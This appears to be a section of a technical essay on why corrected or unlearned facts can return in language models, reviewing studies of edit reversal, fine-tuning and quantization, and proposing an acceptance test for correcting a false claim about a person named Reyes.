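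These animals' response came back without retraining, so at least part of the first learning must have survived. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that none of it survives, because unrewarded trials return its weights to zero. *The computational nature of memory modification* reports that this prediction is widely accepted to be wrong. The four-feature model of Reyes's question has the same weakness, so it can't predict relapse.

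### Relapse in language models

A stored model doesn't change between uses, so the passage of time alone can't cause spontaneous recovery. But the conversation around a question can change, and so can the model's parameters if the developer trains it further or compresses it.

Conversation can have an effect similar to renewal. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested edits such as one that moved Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon, putting a related sentence, such as one about the iPhone, before the question. MEMIT's edits succeeded about 91% of the time when nothing came before the question, but only 69% when the preceding sentence contained distinctive words linked to the old answer. The same sentence interfered more with the edits when it came from the user than from the model.

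The parallel is loose because the rats' boxes were only surroundings, whereas a sentence about the iPhone points directly to Apple. Still, a user could easily mention that people went to jail for bribery before asking about Reyes, so some training examples should follow sentences like that. Park and colleagues' editing method includes distracting text during the edit, which considerably narrowed the gap.

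There is also evidence that old facts survive inside edited models. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a small set of parameters that many ROME and MEMIT edits depend on. They used thousands of edits to train a mask, a list of positions in the edited layer to set to zero, then applied it to edits not used in training.

| | Range across two methods and three models |
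|---|---|
| Share of the edited layer set to zero | 4.5–15.3% |
| Training edits reversed | 82–90% |
| New edits reversed | 68–82% |
| New edits where the top prediction matched the original model's | 60–78% |

An edit counted as reversed if the model again gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one. The result for new edits matters most because the mask could not have memorized those facts. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits make later layers attend too much to the new signal, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

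This shows that someone can recover most of the old facts, not that they come back in ordinary use. Holmov and colleagues trained the mask to favor the original answers, whereas Bouton's rats started pressing again without being trained to. Holmov and colleagues also tested only ROME and MEMIT, which change a few layers, so fine-tuning might leave less of the old fact intact.

Later fine-tuning is a more likely cause of relapse. Across 254 configurations, Cheng and colleagues edited several models, fine-tuned them on other tasks and checked whether the edits survived. The losses varied widely. In Llama 2, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits dropped from 93.2% to 50.5% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and to 24.4% after fine-tuning all the parameters. But fine-tuning all of GPT-J's parameters after 1,000 MEMIT edits lowered success only from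 99.1% to 98.7%.

Cheng and colleagues also measured the share of successful edits that later failed, which reached 25% in one GPT-J test. Some of these figures conflict. In one case, the success rate fell by 66 points, although the paper reports that no successful edit failed. The general finding that fine-tuning can weaken edits seems more reliable than any single number.

Fine-tuning can remove an edit without restoring the model's original answer. One edit changed a model's answer about where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, replacing Paris with Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model said London. Another model returned to its original answer, India. A correction about Reyes could fail in either way, so the test has to check for new false claims as well as the old one.

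Unlearning research has clearer cases of old answers returning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless examples about different people or things brought back forgotten answers when the sentence format was the same, while examples about the same people or things in another format did not. A later batch of yes-or-no questions about other mayors might therefore be riskier for Reyes's correction than a news article about her. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes paraphrasing the material during unlearning as one defense, which is another reason to vary the wording of the in-scope examples.

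*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports something closer to spontaneous recovery. A model learned two sets of facts, then trained on new facts that overlapped with only one set. Its recall of the other set collapsed and then recovered, although the model never saw those facts again. The recovery came from further training rather than the passage of time.

All these studies removed or replaced facts the model had learned, usually true ones with plenty of support in its training data. The claim about Reyes is false, and the model may have produced it by mixing up a few reports. Pavlov noted that weak, newly formed reflexes sometimes didn't recover without fresh reinforcement. A weakly learned false claim might also be less likely to return, but none of these experiments tested that.

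### An acceptance test

A test question that a developer has used to diagnose an error is no longer a fair test of the repair. It makes sense to set aside about a third of the held-out questions and not look at the model's answers to them until the correction seems finished. The limits below are judgment calls.

| What to measure | Baseline | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about Reyes in 300 answers to the target question and new paraphrases | The original model's rate | None |
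| The same, after a related sentence or an objection from the user | The same questions asked alone | None in another 300 |
| Replacement answers in each out-of-scope group | The original model on the same questions | An increase of less than 5 points, even at the top of the 95% interval |
| Other changed answers in each group | How often the original model disagrees with itself when asked twice | The same |

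If none of 300 independent answers contains a false claim, the true rate is probably below 1%. It also matters how often the original model gives different answers to the same question, because a chatbot that samples its answers will change some of them without any training.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) has two useful prompts for the objections. One rejects the new answer and asks the model to think again. The stronger one asserts the old fact and includes an apology, as if the model had already agreed.

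If the developer makes many corrections, the test should also include questions that come with a document. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) found that a long series of edits can change how a model weighs documents against its own memory, even for unedited facts. Ordinary locality scores can miss this change.

The developer should repeat the whole test after any further fine-tuning, including another correction, and after any change to the chatbot's standing instructions. If users will get a compressed version, the developer should repeat the test on that version, because storing the parameters with less precision to save memory can bring back forgotten knowledge. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) is an attempt to reduce this problem.

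After an update, the original model is no longer enough of a baseline, because the update alone may have changed the answers. *When Forgotten Facts Return* handles this in databases of linked facts by applying the same update to a reference model trained without the forgotten facts. Retraining a large language model that way would cost too much, but a developer can apply the update to a copy of the uncorrected model. If both the corrected and uncorrected copies now get Reyes's birthplace wrong, the update probably caused the error. If only the corrected copy does, the correction probably made that answer more fragile.
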